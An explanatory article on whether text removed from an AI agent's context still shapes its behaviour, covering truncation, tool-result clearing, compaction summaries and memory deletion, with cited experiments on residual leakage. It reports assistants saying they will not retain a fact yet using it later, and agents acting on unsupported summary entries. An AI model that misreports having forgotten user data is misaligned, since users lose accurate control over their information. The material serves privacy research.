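# Does Removing Text from an AI Agent's Context Remove Its Influence?

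## How text enters and leaves an agent's context

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act over many steps. At each step the model works from one stretch of text, the context, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. Software drops old messages from the context or replaces them with a summary to save space, and users sometimes want an agent to forget something they told it. Whether removed text still affects what the agent says and does depends a good deal on where the text had spread before it was removed.

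### The model call and the loop around it

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Producing one reply this way is a model call. Calls don't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and the model keeps no record of earlier calls. An agent can repeat what the user typed ten minutes ago because the software sends those words to the model again.

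Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, a paper on training agents to summarize their own history, write the context before step t as

hₜ = (I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here I stands for the instructions and the task, each a for something the model wrote, and each o for what came back, such as a page of search results. Given hₜ, the model writes aₜ. The software carries out any tool request in aₜ, adds aₜ and the result oₜ to the end of hₜ, and calls the model again. This basic loop never removes any text.

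A single web page or source file can add thousands of tokens to an agent's context. Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window, but problems start before the context reaches that limit. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported accuracy drops of 14 to 85% as contexts lengthen, even when all the relevant information is still there. Long contexts also cost more to process. Developers therefore have good reasons to cut text even when they aren't trying to protect privacy or make the agent forget something.

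### One short session

Suppose a user tells an agent that they live at 14 Alder Row, and asks it to find a physiotherapy clinic within walking distance and plan a visit for Thursday. The agent needs three model calls to do this.

| Call | What the context holds | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the user's message with the address | A clinic search with "14 Alder Row" as the starting point |
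| 2 | All of the above, plus the search request and its result: three clinics, 400, 700 and 900 metres away | A plan (leave home at 9:40, walk five minutes to the Harbour Street clinic) and a request to save a note: "Lives at 14 Alder Row. Nearest clinic: Harbour Street." |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the plan, the save request and a confirmation that the note is saved | A reply that the plan is ready and the clinic is five minutes from home |

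The user typed the address once, but by the end the context contains it three times, in the user's message, the search request and the save request. The clinic list and the plan do not contain it, but anyone who knows where the three clinics are could use the distances to work out roughly where the user lives.

The note is one of two things that now also exist outside the context. It is in persistent memory, which is text that the agent stores elsewhere and the software brings back in later calls or sessions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this structured note-taking, which lets an agent track its progress without keeping everything in context. A new session next month can begin with the address already in its context, even with no conversation history.

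The other is the key-value cache. For every token it processes, a model computes intermediate results ("keys" and "values") that it reuses when processing later tokens. Servers store these results so that they do not have to reprocess an unchanged beginning at every call. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the stored results for later tokens already reflect the earlier ones.

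### What each kind of removal does to the session

Truncation drops the oldest messages until the context is short enough. Google's Chrome browser does this by default to conversations with its built-in model, "silently discarding conversation history" when the context overflows, according to Google's *Session compacting with the Prompt API*. In the clinic session, plain truncation first removes the user's message, which contains the address, then the search request, then the list of clinics. The plan and the save request remain, and the save request still quotes the address.

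Agent software is often more selective about what it removes, which works against the user here. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight removal methods drawn from deployed systems and, under all eight, kept the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the task instruction word for word. An agent is useless without its task, but the task instruction in this case includes the user's address. Truncation under that rule would remove the search and the clinic list but keep the one sentence the user might want removed.

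Tool-result clearing replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeps the messages around them. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, begins with the oldest result and spares the three most recent tool uses. The clinic session has only two tool uses, so clearing would reach it only after the agent had made more tool calls. It would then remove the list of clinics but keep the search request, because by default it clears only what a tool returned. A developer can switch on a separate option that also clears the parameters of the model's calls, which in this session would remove the address from both requests but not from the user's message. Clearing happens on the server just before the text reaches the model, and the developer's application keeps the full history.

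Compaction replaces earlier history with a summary that a model writes. Jiang and colleagues give the new context as

h′ₜ = (I, m, aₜ₋ₖ, oₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where m is the summary and the last k steps stay as they were (they use k = 1). The exact wording of everything between the task and those last steps is gone. What the wording conveyed may well survive, since a summary can carry removed content, and "user at 14 Alder Row, chose Harbour Street clinic, visit planned for Thursday" would be a perfectly good summary of the session. In this scheme I survives as well, and with it the user's message. Other systems replace the whole history. The address then survives in the context only if the summary includes it.

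Zhang and colleagues let the agent delete text more selectively. Each turn in the context has an identifier, which the agent can use to choose turns to delete, and it can write a note to replace them. The agent could remove only the clinic search. But it writes the note while the turns it will delete are still in its context, and the note is meant to let it continue as if it still had what mattered in them.

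Software can also move an item out of the context and leave a pointer to it. According to the blogger finisky's *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent does this when a tool result is very long (by default, more than 50,000 characters). It writes the full text to a file and leaves the file's location and a preview of about two kilobytes in the context. If the clinic search had returned a result that long, most of it would leave the context, but the agent could retrieve it all with one more tool call.

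Deleting a stored record removes it from persistent memory but not from the current context. If the user has the note deleted, later sessions will no longer open with it, but the current session still contains the user's original message and the save request, which quotes the note in full.

Telling the model to forget something does not remove it from the context. The software adds the user's request to the end of the context, so the next call still contains the address and everything the agent made from it. If the user writes "please forget that I live at 14 Alder Row", the request adds the address to the context a fourth time. The model may comply by never mentioning the address again, but it does so with the address still in its context.

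### What goes into the summary, and when

Compaction is the least predictable method, because a model decides what to keep. It is also common. Satish and colleagues cite a trace of 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens served. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

The model writes its summary in response to a fixed prompt. In Anthropic's software kit for developers, the prompt has five headings: the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps, and "context to preserve". The last covers the user's preferences, non-obvious details and any promises made to the user. The model is told to "err on the side of including information" that would prevent repeated work. An earlier default prompt, in Anthropic's *Compaction*, is a looser request for "anything that would be helpful".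 Jiang and colleagues ask for a handoff note to another agent, including any critical data it needs to continue. In one of their prompts, Satish and colleagues ask for exact commands and test results, quoted verbatim where possible.

For an agent that plans walks to clinics, a home address fits nearly all of these descriptions. None of the prompts includes an instruction to omit material that someone wants removed. Developers can add such an instruction, since Anthropic lets them replace the default prompt entirely, but omitting the material then depends on the model following it.

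With OpenAI, developers cannot read the result, because its servers return an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next call. OpenAI describes this item as opaque and not meant for human interpretation. A developer therefore cannot directly check whether it still contains 14 Alder Row. OpenAI also offers a separate compaction service whose output can include items from the old context alongside the encrypted one, and it tells developers to pass that output on without pruning it.

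As for timing, the two companies' documentation and the survey of coding agents by Satish and colleagues give the following picture.

| System | When compaction happens | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, automatic | At a token count the developer sets, at least 50,000 (150,000 by default in the earlier documentation) | Nothing before the summary, unless the developer puts recent messages back |
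| Claude API, on demand | When the developer's code requests it | Recent turns, if the developer chooses |
| OpenAI API | At a token count the developer sets, or on request | Possibly some earlier items, with the separate service |
| OpenHands | After 80 events by default | The first few events and the latest ones |
| Gemini CLI | At half of the context window | The last 30% of the history |
| Claude Code | Close to the limit (97% of a window of a million tokens) | None of the history |

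Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends the on-demand version wherever it is available. Code that controls when compaction happens can also compact much earlier. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic has recommended compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. A session may go through compaction several times, and the input for each later summary includes the previous one.

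### Saving space is not the same goal as forgetting

A developer who compacts a session to save space wants the agent to carry on as before, but a user who asks an agent to forget an address wants it to act as if it had never received the address. These goals conflict, and nearly all the design and testing has gone into saving space.

Developers judge methods for shortening context by task performance and resource use. Anthropic reported that context editing improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks, or 39% with its memory tool, and cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web-search test. Satish and colleagues made nearly 35,000 agent runs under 65 removal policies and recorded task success, tokens, time and cost. They did not test whether agents kept acting on text a policy had removed, which their purpose did not require. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains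 a model to write better summaries and rewards it only for final task success.

Jiang and colleagues are the most explicit. They add a training penalty for any change in behaviour that compaction causes:

KL( π(· | h′ₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ) )

The symbol π(· | h) stands for the probabilities the model gives to its possible next actions in context h. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are the same. The penalty therefore pushes the agent with the summary to act as it would have acted with the full history. A small model trained this way scored 4.6 and 4.3 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than the same model trained on task success alone. Chen and colleagues use a similar standard for summaries, which they call sufficiency. It requires the agent to act as it would have acted without compaction. This is the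 opposite of what a test of forgetting needs, because a summary with a perfect score would leave the agent behaving as though the address were still in its context.

Some products also prompt the model to save text before they remove it. When the context nears the clearing threshold and the memory tool is on, Anthropic's system automatically warns the model so that it can first write important information to its memory files. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also does this by default before compaction when a memory tool is available, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. So in a long session, the agent can be prompted to save the address to more durable storage because it is about to be removed from the context.

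## What it would mean for removed text to have no influence

A short argument seems to show that deleting text from an agent's context is always enough:

1. The model's weights do not change from one call to the next.
2. What the model writes depends only on its weights, its current input and chance.
3. The removed text is not in the current input.
4. Nothing in the current input came from the removed text.

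If all four premises are true, the removed text cannot affect what the model writes next. Whether they are true depends on the session, and some are much safer to assume than others.

### Testing the premises

The weights do stay the same within a session, as Ohrimenko notes in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on deleting messages from chat histories. The first premise can fail over a longer period, because companies train later models on some of their users' conversations. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on what people write to it unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business plans and the API, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and opting out covers only new conversations. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if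 the user allows it and leaves deleted conversations out of future training. Deleting a conversation does not change a model already trained on it.

The premise about weights, input and chance holds as long as any cached results are the ones the model would compute from the current input. A server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it can skip text it has already processed. If the server cut the address out of the cache but kept the results for everything after it, the model's next output could still depend on the address, because the model computed those later results with the address in its input. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of cut on running agents, which still revealed the information they were supposed to forget in 13 to 93% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. Commercial caching normally avoids the problem.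 Anthropic, for example, reuses stored results only when the beginning of the new request matches exactly, and recomputes everything after any change.

For text to be gone from the input, every copy must be gone, and the text must stay out of every later call. The clinic session held the address in three places, and the saved note can bring it back next month. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "split forgetting" for removal that succeeds in one place while another still exposes the information. Its example is also an old address, deleted from its record but still present in a cached response.

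The fourth premise is the one that usually fails. Anything the agent wrote while the text was in its context may contain some of the text's information, and so may anything the agent later wrote from that. These replies, plans, summaries, notes and files are derived items. Ohrimenko describes a small model that received only the last five messages at each call. By message 8, the user's opening statement about where they lived had dropped out of the context. Message 8 still contained information about the location because the model had read the opening message when writing message 4, and message 4 when writing message 8.

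The model's written reasoning is a derived item that is easy to overlook. Claude models can write out reasoning before they reply, and according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, they can build on it in later turns if the developer's code sends it back. On Anthropic's newest models, this reasoning stays valid when Anthropic's server clears an old tool result, so the list of clinics could disappear while the model's reasoning about it remained. But Anthropic warns that editing an earlier message in the developer's own copy of the history can invalidate the reasoning in every later turn. That is a technical inconvenience, but it helps a user who wants something forgotten.

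This wording of the fourth premise is still a little too narrow. The premise should be that the current input is the same as it would have been if the text had never arrived. Because the agent knew the address, it never had to ask for it, so the context lacks a question and answer that would otherwise be there. The address caused that difference, even though the missing exchange isn't text "produced from" the address.

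### The never-exposed control

Removed text still influences an agent to the extent that the agent behaves differently from a never-exposed control, which is an otherwise identical agent that never received the text.

Cryptographers had already applied the same standard to companies that store personal data. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) calls its approach "leave no trace". After a deletion request, the company's memory and its communications with everyone else should look the same as if the user had never sent the data.

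Researchers can build and run the control for agents. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, stored a summary containing it and then deleted the original record. A matched control agent went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the secret. When asked one direct question, the exposed agent revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases and the control never did, which rules out lucky guesses.

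Asking the agent whether it used the text would be easier but unreliable. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models the same questions with and without a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion had changed a model's answer, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged this in only 1 to 31% of cases.

Yao and colleagues write the comparison out for a whole session. Let Rₜ be the state of the running agent after step t, including its cached results, its working memory and any tool calls it has planned but not yet made. Let oₜ be whatever arrives from outside at that step, such as a user's message, a stored memory or the result of a tool call. The model and its software together turn one state into the next:

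Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The text to forget, z, first arrives at step τ. A parallel run starts from the same initial state and receives the same inputs, except that z is missing at step τ:

Rₜ⁻ᶻ = F(Rₜ₋₁⁻ᶻ, oₜ⁻ᶻ)

A forgetting operation U is exact if it turns the agent's present state into the state of the parallel run:

U(Rₜ, z) = Rₜ⁻ᶻ

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so there is also a version in terms of probabilities:

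D( P(· | U(Rₜ, z)), P(· | Rₜ⁻ᶻ) ) ≤ ε

P(· | R) is the probabilities of the agent's possible future behaviour from state R, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and ε is the largest difference we accept. Exact forgetting is the stronger condition, because an agent in the same state as the control will respond like the control to any question. The weaker condition allows the states to differ if the effect on behaviour is small, and checking it takes many samples because even two runs of the same agent differ. The original run and the control run are identical up to the step before z arrives, which is why Yao and colleagues can prove that going back to that step and rerunning the rest without z gives exact forgetting under certain assumptions.

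The formula changes only the input at step τ, which causes a problem in the clinic session. The user's first message gives the address. Without it, the agent would presumably ask where the user lives instead of searching around 14 Alder Row. But in the parallel run, the agent still receives three clinics with their distances from an address it was never given. For the control to be useful, its tool results must follow from its own requests. Yao and colleagues' system can rerun harmless tools instead of reusing the recorded results, and it would have to do so in this session.

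### Direct and mediated influence

Text can affect an agent's output by a direct path, in which the model reads the text itself, or by a mediated path, in which the model reads items derived from it. Removing the text eliminates only the direct path.

Suppose software deletes the user's message about 14 Alder Row but nothing else in the session. If the user then asks when to leave on Thursday, the agent can still answer 9:40, because that time is in the plan. The agent calculated it from a five-minute walk that starts at the deleted address. If the user asks for their address, the agent can copy it from the save request. The never-exposed control could do neither, because it has no plan and no address.

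The two paths can be given numbers. Write Y(a, b) for how often the agent makes some particular choice. Set a to 1 if the text itself is in the context and 0 if it is not, and set b to 1 if the derived items come from the exposed run and 0 if they come from the control. Then

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The left side is the total effect of the text. The first bracket is the part that deleting the text removes, and the second is the part that remains because the derived items are still there.

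Yao and colleagues measured all three quantities in one experiment. A user told an agent to avoid one provider and later revoked the preference, and the agent then chose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. The agent avoided the first provider every time when nothing was removed, 80% of the time when the original text was removed but the derived items were kept, and 32% of the time in the control. The total effect was therefore 68 percentage points, of which removing the text eliminated 20 and left 48.

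These figures are rough because they come from 30 episodes, each run with the two options in both orders. The split also depends on what is held fixed. If either the text or the derived items alone would have made the agent avoid the provider, this calculation assigns the shared part to the mediated path. That seems right here because deleting only the text leaves the derived items in place. Assuming that an agent with no preference would choose evenly, instead of using the control's 32%, would have understated the remaining influence.

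### Three kinds of residue

Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of residue that raw deletion can leave behind.

Content residue is surviving text that still states the removed information, in the original words or in others. The saved note "Lives at 14 Alder Row" is content residue. A summary that gave the user's home as "the fourteenth house on Alder Row" would be too, but a search for the exact address would find only the note.

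Derivational residue is material that lets someone work out the information, though no single item states it. For example, the distances in the clinic list show roughly where the user lives. A search for the address would not find this list, and a person reading it might notice nothing private.

Behavioural residue is a lasting change in what the agent chooses. After the user deletes the address, the agent might keep suggesting pharmacies and gyms near Harbour Street because its notes describe that area as convenient. The provider experiment measured this kind of residue in agents that acted on the revoked preference without ever stating it.

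An item can belong to more than one of these kinds. The plan to leave at 9:40 for a five-minute walk gives a clue to where the user lives, and it also affects what the agent does on Thursday. The kinds differ in how one would find the residue: by reading the surviving text, by trying to reconstruct the information from several items together, or by comparing the agent's choices with the control's.

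### Leakage, suppression and unlearning in weights

Leakage means that the agent gives out the information, and it can occur with or without influence. In the provider experiment, the removed text influenced the agent, but the agent did not leak the reason. Leakage can occur without influence when the agent can get the fact from a source unconnected with the removed text, in which case the control can give it out too. Saleh and colleagues therefore count a correct answer from the exposed agent as a disclosure even if the control also gives it, and use the difference between the two agents only to decide what caused the disclosure. A user worried about a stalker cares about leakage, while someone who wants an agent to stop acting on an old preference cares about influence.

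Suppression by instruction leaves the text in place and tells the agent not to mention it. Yao and colleagues found that this looked fairly effective on an ordinary task but failed when they varied the question. In every episode of their audit, at least one of six probes got the agent to reveal the target. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough by itself in 87 to 100% of cases. The instruction also didn't change the agent's choice of provider, which was exactly the same as with no forgetting. Even an agent that never revealed the target would differ from the control, because it would be withholding an answer that the control doesn't know.

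Unlearning in weights deals with information that a model picked up in training. The ideal reference is a model retrained without the data, and exact unlearning, as Xu and colleagues define it, requires the altered weights to have the same probability distribution as the retrained ones. This comparison follows the same logic as the never-exposed control but is much harder to carry out, because retraining a large model is often infeasible, while rerunning a session can take little compute. The two problems also need separate remedies. Deleting a public figure's address from an agent's context does not remove a copy the model learned in training, and the never-exposed control would have that copy too.

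### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to most of the clinic session. It is harder to apply to the cases below, some of which require deciding what the user wants.

Suppose the user stated the address in the first message, repeated it an hour later, and then deleted the first message. A control that never saw the first message still knows the address from the second. By the definition, the first message may have very little influence left, but the user has gained almost nothing because z covers only that message. If the user wants the fact forgotten, z has to include every message in which they stated it, including the request to forget it if that repeats the address. Ohrimenko allows for this by letting a deletion request identify either one message or everything that matches a query.

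Influence is also hard to judge when the agent would have acted the same way without the text. If the town has only one physiotherapy clinic, the agent will choose it whatever the user's address. Zhou and colleagues would classify the address as non-influential for that choice. Their test generates four answers without the information, and if three or more match the answer the information points to, the information does not count as influential. They say this measures dependence, not what the model relied on internally. That seems right for forgetting, because an agent that acts like the control in every respect has forgotten, whatever went on inside it. But matching the control in every respect is a demanding standard. The address makes no difference to the choice of clinic but still determines when the user has to leave home, so a test that checked only the choice of clinic would miss that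 influence.

Their definition is also narrower because they count a suggestion as non-influential if it pushes the model to an answer other than the suggested one, for instance by prompting a correction. Any change counts as influence when the comparison is with a control that was never exposed to the suggestion.

Placeholders cause another problem. When Anthropic's server clears a tool result, it leaves text indicating to the model that a result was removed. The control has no such text, so strictly speaking the agent has not reached the control's state, and the difference could matter if the agent reacts by running the search again. Garg and colleagues noted the same problem in ordinary storage, where a gap between files can reveal that a file was deleted, how large it was and perhaps whose it was. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) connects deletion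 with history independence, a property of data structures whose stored form does not reveal the order of past operations. An agent's context would need a similar property to pass the strict test.

Most users would probably accept a placeholder if it revealed nothing about the address. Saleh and colleagues use a different control that can test for this. Their control agent goes through the same deletion procedure, but the deleted message is neutral. If both agents then have the same placeholder in their contexts, any difference between them comes from the content of the removed text, not from the removal itself.

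Other facts may also point to the removed one. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied each secret without stating it. Models could not recover a secret from any one of these messages, but they recovered 96 to 99% of the secrets when given all the messages that implied them. When the researchers deleted the message stating the secret and everything derived from it, models given the relevant surviving material still recovered 85 to 99%. *MemLeak* (2026) reports a smaller effect. After deletion, direct questions recovered the deleted information less than 1% of the time, but it could be recovered from related text still in memory 18.3% of the time.

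Much of this is leakage rather than influence when judged against the never-exposed control, because an agent that was never told the secret would have the same evidence and could draw the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues include independent correlated facts in a removal only if the request covers them. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a deletion must also break every combination of messages that implies the secret. This takes an average of only three further deletions per secret, if one knows which messages to choose. But the control would still have had those messages, so deleting them is over-deletion when judged against that control, even if it is what the user wanted. A user who says "forget my address" may mean the sentence or the knowledge, and the definition doesn't determine which, so software would have to ask.

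The hardest case is one where the user would have written different messages if the removed text had never been there. After reading the plan, the user might write, "Make it 9:50, I can see the clinic from my window." Without the address, there would have been no plan and no such message. Nobody can find out what the user would have written instead. Yao and colleagues keep later inputs unchanged and acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover human messages that would have changed.

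Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, defend a similar choice on principle. In their example, Alice posts on a public bulletin board, Bob copies and reposts her messages, and Alice then asks for deletion. They compare the board's state with one in which Alice never took part but Bob sent the same messages, so Bob's copies stay. They argue that the stricter standard of Garg and colleagues, which also covers what other people see, rules out bulletin boards, because people post there for others to read.

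The principle fits an agent imperfectly because Alice and Bob are often the same person. Cohen and colleagues' comparison leaves out all of Alice's messages, but someone who wants one fact forgotten usually wants to keep the rest of the conversation. Garg and colleagues require the person to delete everything they sent, which avoids the difficulty but loses the whole session. For an agent, the workable compromise is to keep the user's other messages fixed, let the model and its tools respond again, and show the user any later message that still gives the fact away. The message about the window would be one of those, because it narrows the search to the houses that overlook the clinic, even though it never mentions Alder Row.

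## What a running conversation and its summaries keep

Within a single conversation, the model's replies or summaries can preserve a fact after the message that stated it has left the context.

### How a fact survives a sliding window

The simplest case is Ohrimenko's five-message window, which the table below traces reply by reply. The user writes the odd-numbered messages, and gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes the even-numbered ones. In message 1, the user says where they live.

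| Message the model writes | Messages in its context | Possible sources for the location |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Message 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | Messages 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | Messages 1, 2 and 4 |
| 8 | 3 to 7 | Message 4 |

When the model wrote message 8, message 4 was the only source of the location left, and that was enough.

With a window of five, each reply stays in the context for only the next two replies. Message 4 is there for messages 6 and 8 but not for message 10. Message 8 is still there for messages 10 and 12, and if either of them uses the location, the fact lasts for another two replies. It disappears only once two replies in a row contain nothing about it and the user's recent messages don't either. The size of the window therefore doesn't limit how long the fact can last. That depends on how often the conversation comes back to it, and a user who keeps asking about nearby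 clinics, shops and buses comes back to their location often.

### What came back in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried to remove information from three commercial assistants. In ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, the user shared a fact and then asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. ChatGPT lets users delete a whole conversation or an entry in its saved memory, but not a single message, so the original statement remained in the conversation. OpenAI warns that removing information may require deleting the chat in which the user shared it.

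A user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to remove a sensitive fact. The fact disappeared from Copilot's "Saved memories", and Copilot replied that it would not retain the information. Copilot still mentioned the fact later in the same conversation, because the chat history contained it.

Google's Gemini allows finer deletion, letting users remove individual prompts. In one conversation, a user asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to rely only on information from the chat, then said that they lived in Paris. They asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The user then deleted four messages: the statement about Paris, Gemini's acknowledgement, the question about the river and the answer naming the Seine and Paris. The remaining conversation no longer contained the word "Paris", but it still included a reply that swimming in the Seine is generally prohibited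 and a list of three museums, beginning with the Louvre.

The user then asked for a job application paragraph that had to name a preferred city. Gemini wrote that the preferred location was Paris.

Each of these is a single demonstration without a control run, so they don't show how often removed information comes back. The first two are also unsurprising, since the user's message never left the conversation. The Gemini case is stronger evidence. The surviving replies are derivational residue. Neither states where the user lives, but an assistant that had never learned the location could not have answered a question about swimming "here" with the Seine. Gemini might have guessed Paris, but the three Paris museums in the context are a more likely explanation. It probably didn't use the user's actual location either, because the test took place outside France. Ohrimenko reported the behaviour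 to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

### What a summary carries on

Compaction can keep a fact from any part of the history, because a model reads the old messages before its summary replaces them. But Satish and colleagues describe systems that clear old tool results before summarizing the rest. In such a system, the model summarizing the clinic session would not receive the list of clinics, but it would still receive the plan the agent had made from it.

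*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examines what compaction summaries contain. Min and Chen used the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and users. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. A second model, Jev, judged whether the content of each entry came from a tool result or from the previous summary.

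| Section of the summary | Entries | Entries with no source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1% |

More than half of the entries were exact identifiers, and nearly all of those had a source. 14 Alder Row would probably appear in this section, copied accurately.

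The to-dos and decisions in a summary carry content forward through the summarizing model's inferences. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. The prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex includes "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". The summarizing model therefore has to work out a plan as well as record what happened, and it writes both into the same document. The agent that reads the summary cannot tell the summarizing model's inferences from what a tool returned.

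The percentages in the last two rows are high partly because Min and Chen don't count the user's task as a source, so an entry that only repeats the task counts as having none. They also report that Jev errs towards finding no source, so the figures are upper bounds. Of the entries without a source, 90.6% were correct, compared with 92.2% of those with one.

But wrong entries can do a lot of damage. After setting aside a faulty group of tasks, Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and tool results contradicted another three. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to send the list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including some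 the friend had not asked for. In another, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing its answer to "no".

In both cases, the agent followed the summary's version of the user's instruction, even though the original was still in the context word for word. This suggests that derived text won't reliably have less effect than the original.

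Suppose the summary of the clinic session includes the entry "Next step: remind the user at 9:35 to leave for Harbour Street". If the user then deletes the message with the address, the reminder remains, and nothing in it shows that it depends on the deleted message. The agent will probably treat it as settled. Developers know about the general problem. Hermes, a self-hosted agent from Nous Research, puts a notice before every summary telling the model to treat the summary as "background reference, NOT as active instructions".

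Min and Chen's study shows how summaries influence an agent, but it doesn't measure forgetting because they deleted nothing at a user's request. They relied on language models to trace the failures. A bad entry didn't always lead to failure, since in the habit-log task the entry was present in all three runs and the agent failed in two.

In their data, 20.5% of the decisions and to-dos without a source reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. If every entry had the same 20.5% chance of surviving each summary, fewer than 1% would have lasted that long, so an entry that survives once seems more likely to survive again. Most of these entries disappear, but the summarizing model writes new ones each time, so the average stays at about four per summary.

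Min and Chen's remedy is to delete entries without a source before the agent reads the summary. They compared the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary summary | After deleting entries without a source | No compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
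| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

This makes agents more reliable, but it would do little for a user who wants an address forgotten. The filter kept 93 to 97% of exact identifiers, because they had come from tool results. It also accepts the previous summary as a source. Once one summary contains the address, a later summary can repeat it and pass the test, even if the user has deleted every message that contained it.

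### Deleting the record, instructing the agent and removing the source

Yao and colleagues measured how often information survives different attempts to remove it. They built 280 episodes from three existing collections of agent tasks. In the 100 episodes from LongMemEval, the information to remove was a fact about the user from persistent memory. In the 100 from ToolSandbox, it was an identifier in a tool result. The other 80 came from AgentDojo and covered messaging, office work, banking and travel.

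Each episode started with ordinary steps and then introduced the target. The agent then used the target in at least one more step, where it wrote an answer and, depending on the collection, a summary or a plan for a later tool call. The researchers copied the agent's state at that point, applied a different forgetting method to each copy and gave every copy the same new task. Most of these tasks, such as booking an appointment near the user's home, called for the target. An episode counted as a leak if the target appeared in the agent's answer, in a tool call or in something it saved to memory.

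These are the results for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights):

| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Delete the record in persistent memory | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% |
| Remove only the source text from the context | 84% | 94% | 39% |
| Never-exposed control | 0% | 0% | 0% |

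Deleting the memory record made no difference because it left the current session unchanged. According to Yao and colleagues, deployed agent software offers only this kind of forgetting. On ToolSandbox, 98% of the leaks under the first two methods were in the part of a tool call that determines where the call goes, so a user who read only the agent's replies would have missed nearly all of them.

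Removing the source text did little better on two of the three collections, because the agent's own answers, summaries and plans still contained the target. The researchers confirmed this by varying how much the agent had written. Removing the source brought leakage to zero when the agent had not yet written anything based on the target. As the agent added an answer, a plan and a summary, leakage rose to between 33% and 97%, depending on the collection. Whether the target arrived early or late in the session made little difference. Deleting a message before the agent has replied to it may therefore be enough, but the same deletion a few steps later will probably fail.

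The 39% for AgentDojo seems peculiar to Llama. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two other models with about 7 billion parameters, and with each model source removal leaked in at least 92% of AgentDojo episodes.

### Why an instruction to forget looks better than it is

Going by the table, telling the agent to forget is much the best of the three methods, with no leaks at all on AgentDojo. But each of those figures comes from one question per episode. Yao and colleagues then took 30 episodes from each collection and put six questions to each copy of the agent:

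- the ordinary task
- a direct question about the target
- a prompt to think step by step
- a question about what the agent had been told to forget
- a request to list what it knew
- a partial statement for it to complete

The instructed agent revealed the target in every episode. Source removal did slightly better on this test, with the agent leaking the target in 80% of episodes on LongMemEval, 97% on ToolSandbox and 73% on AgentDojo. The control agent, which was never exposed to the target, did not leak it under any of the questions.

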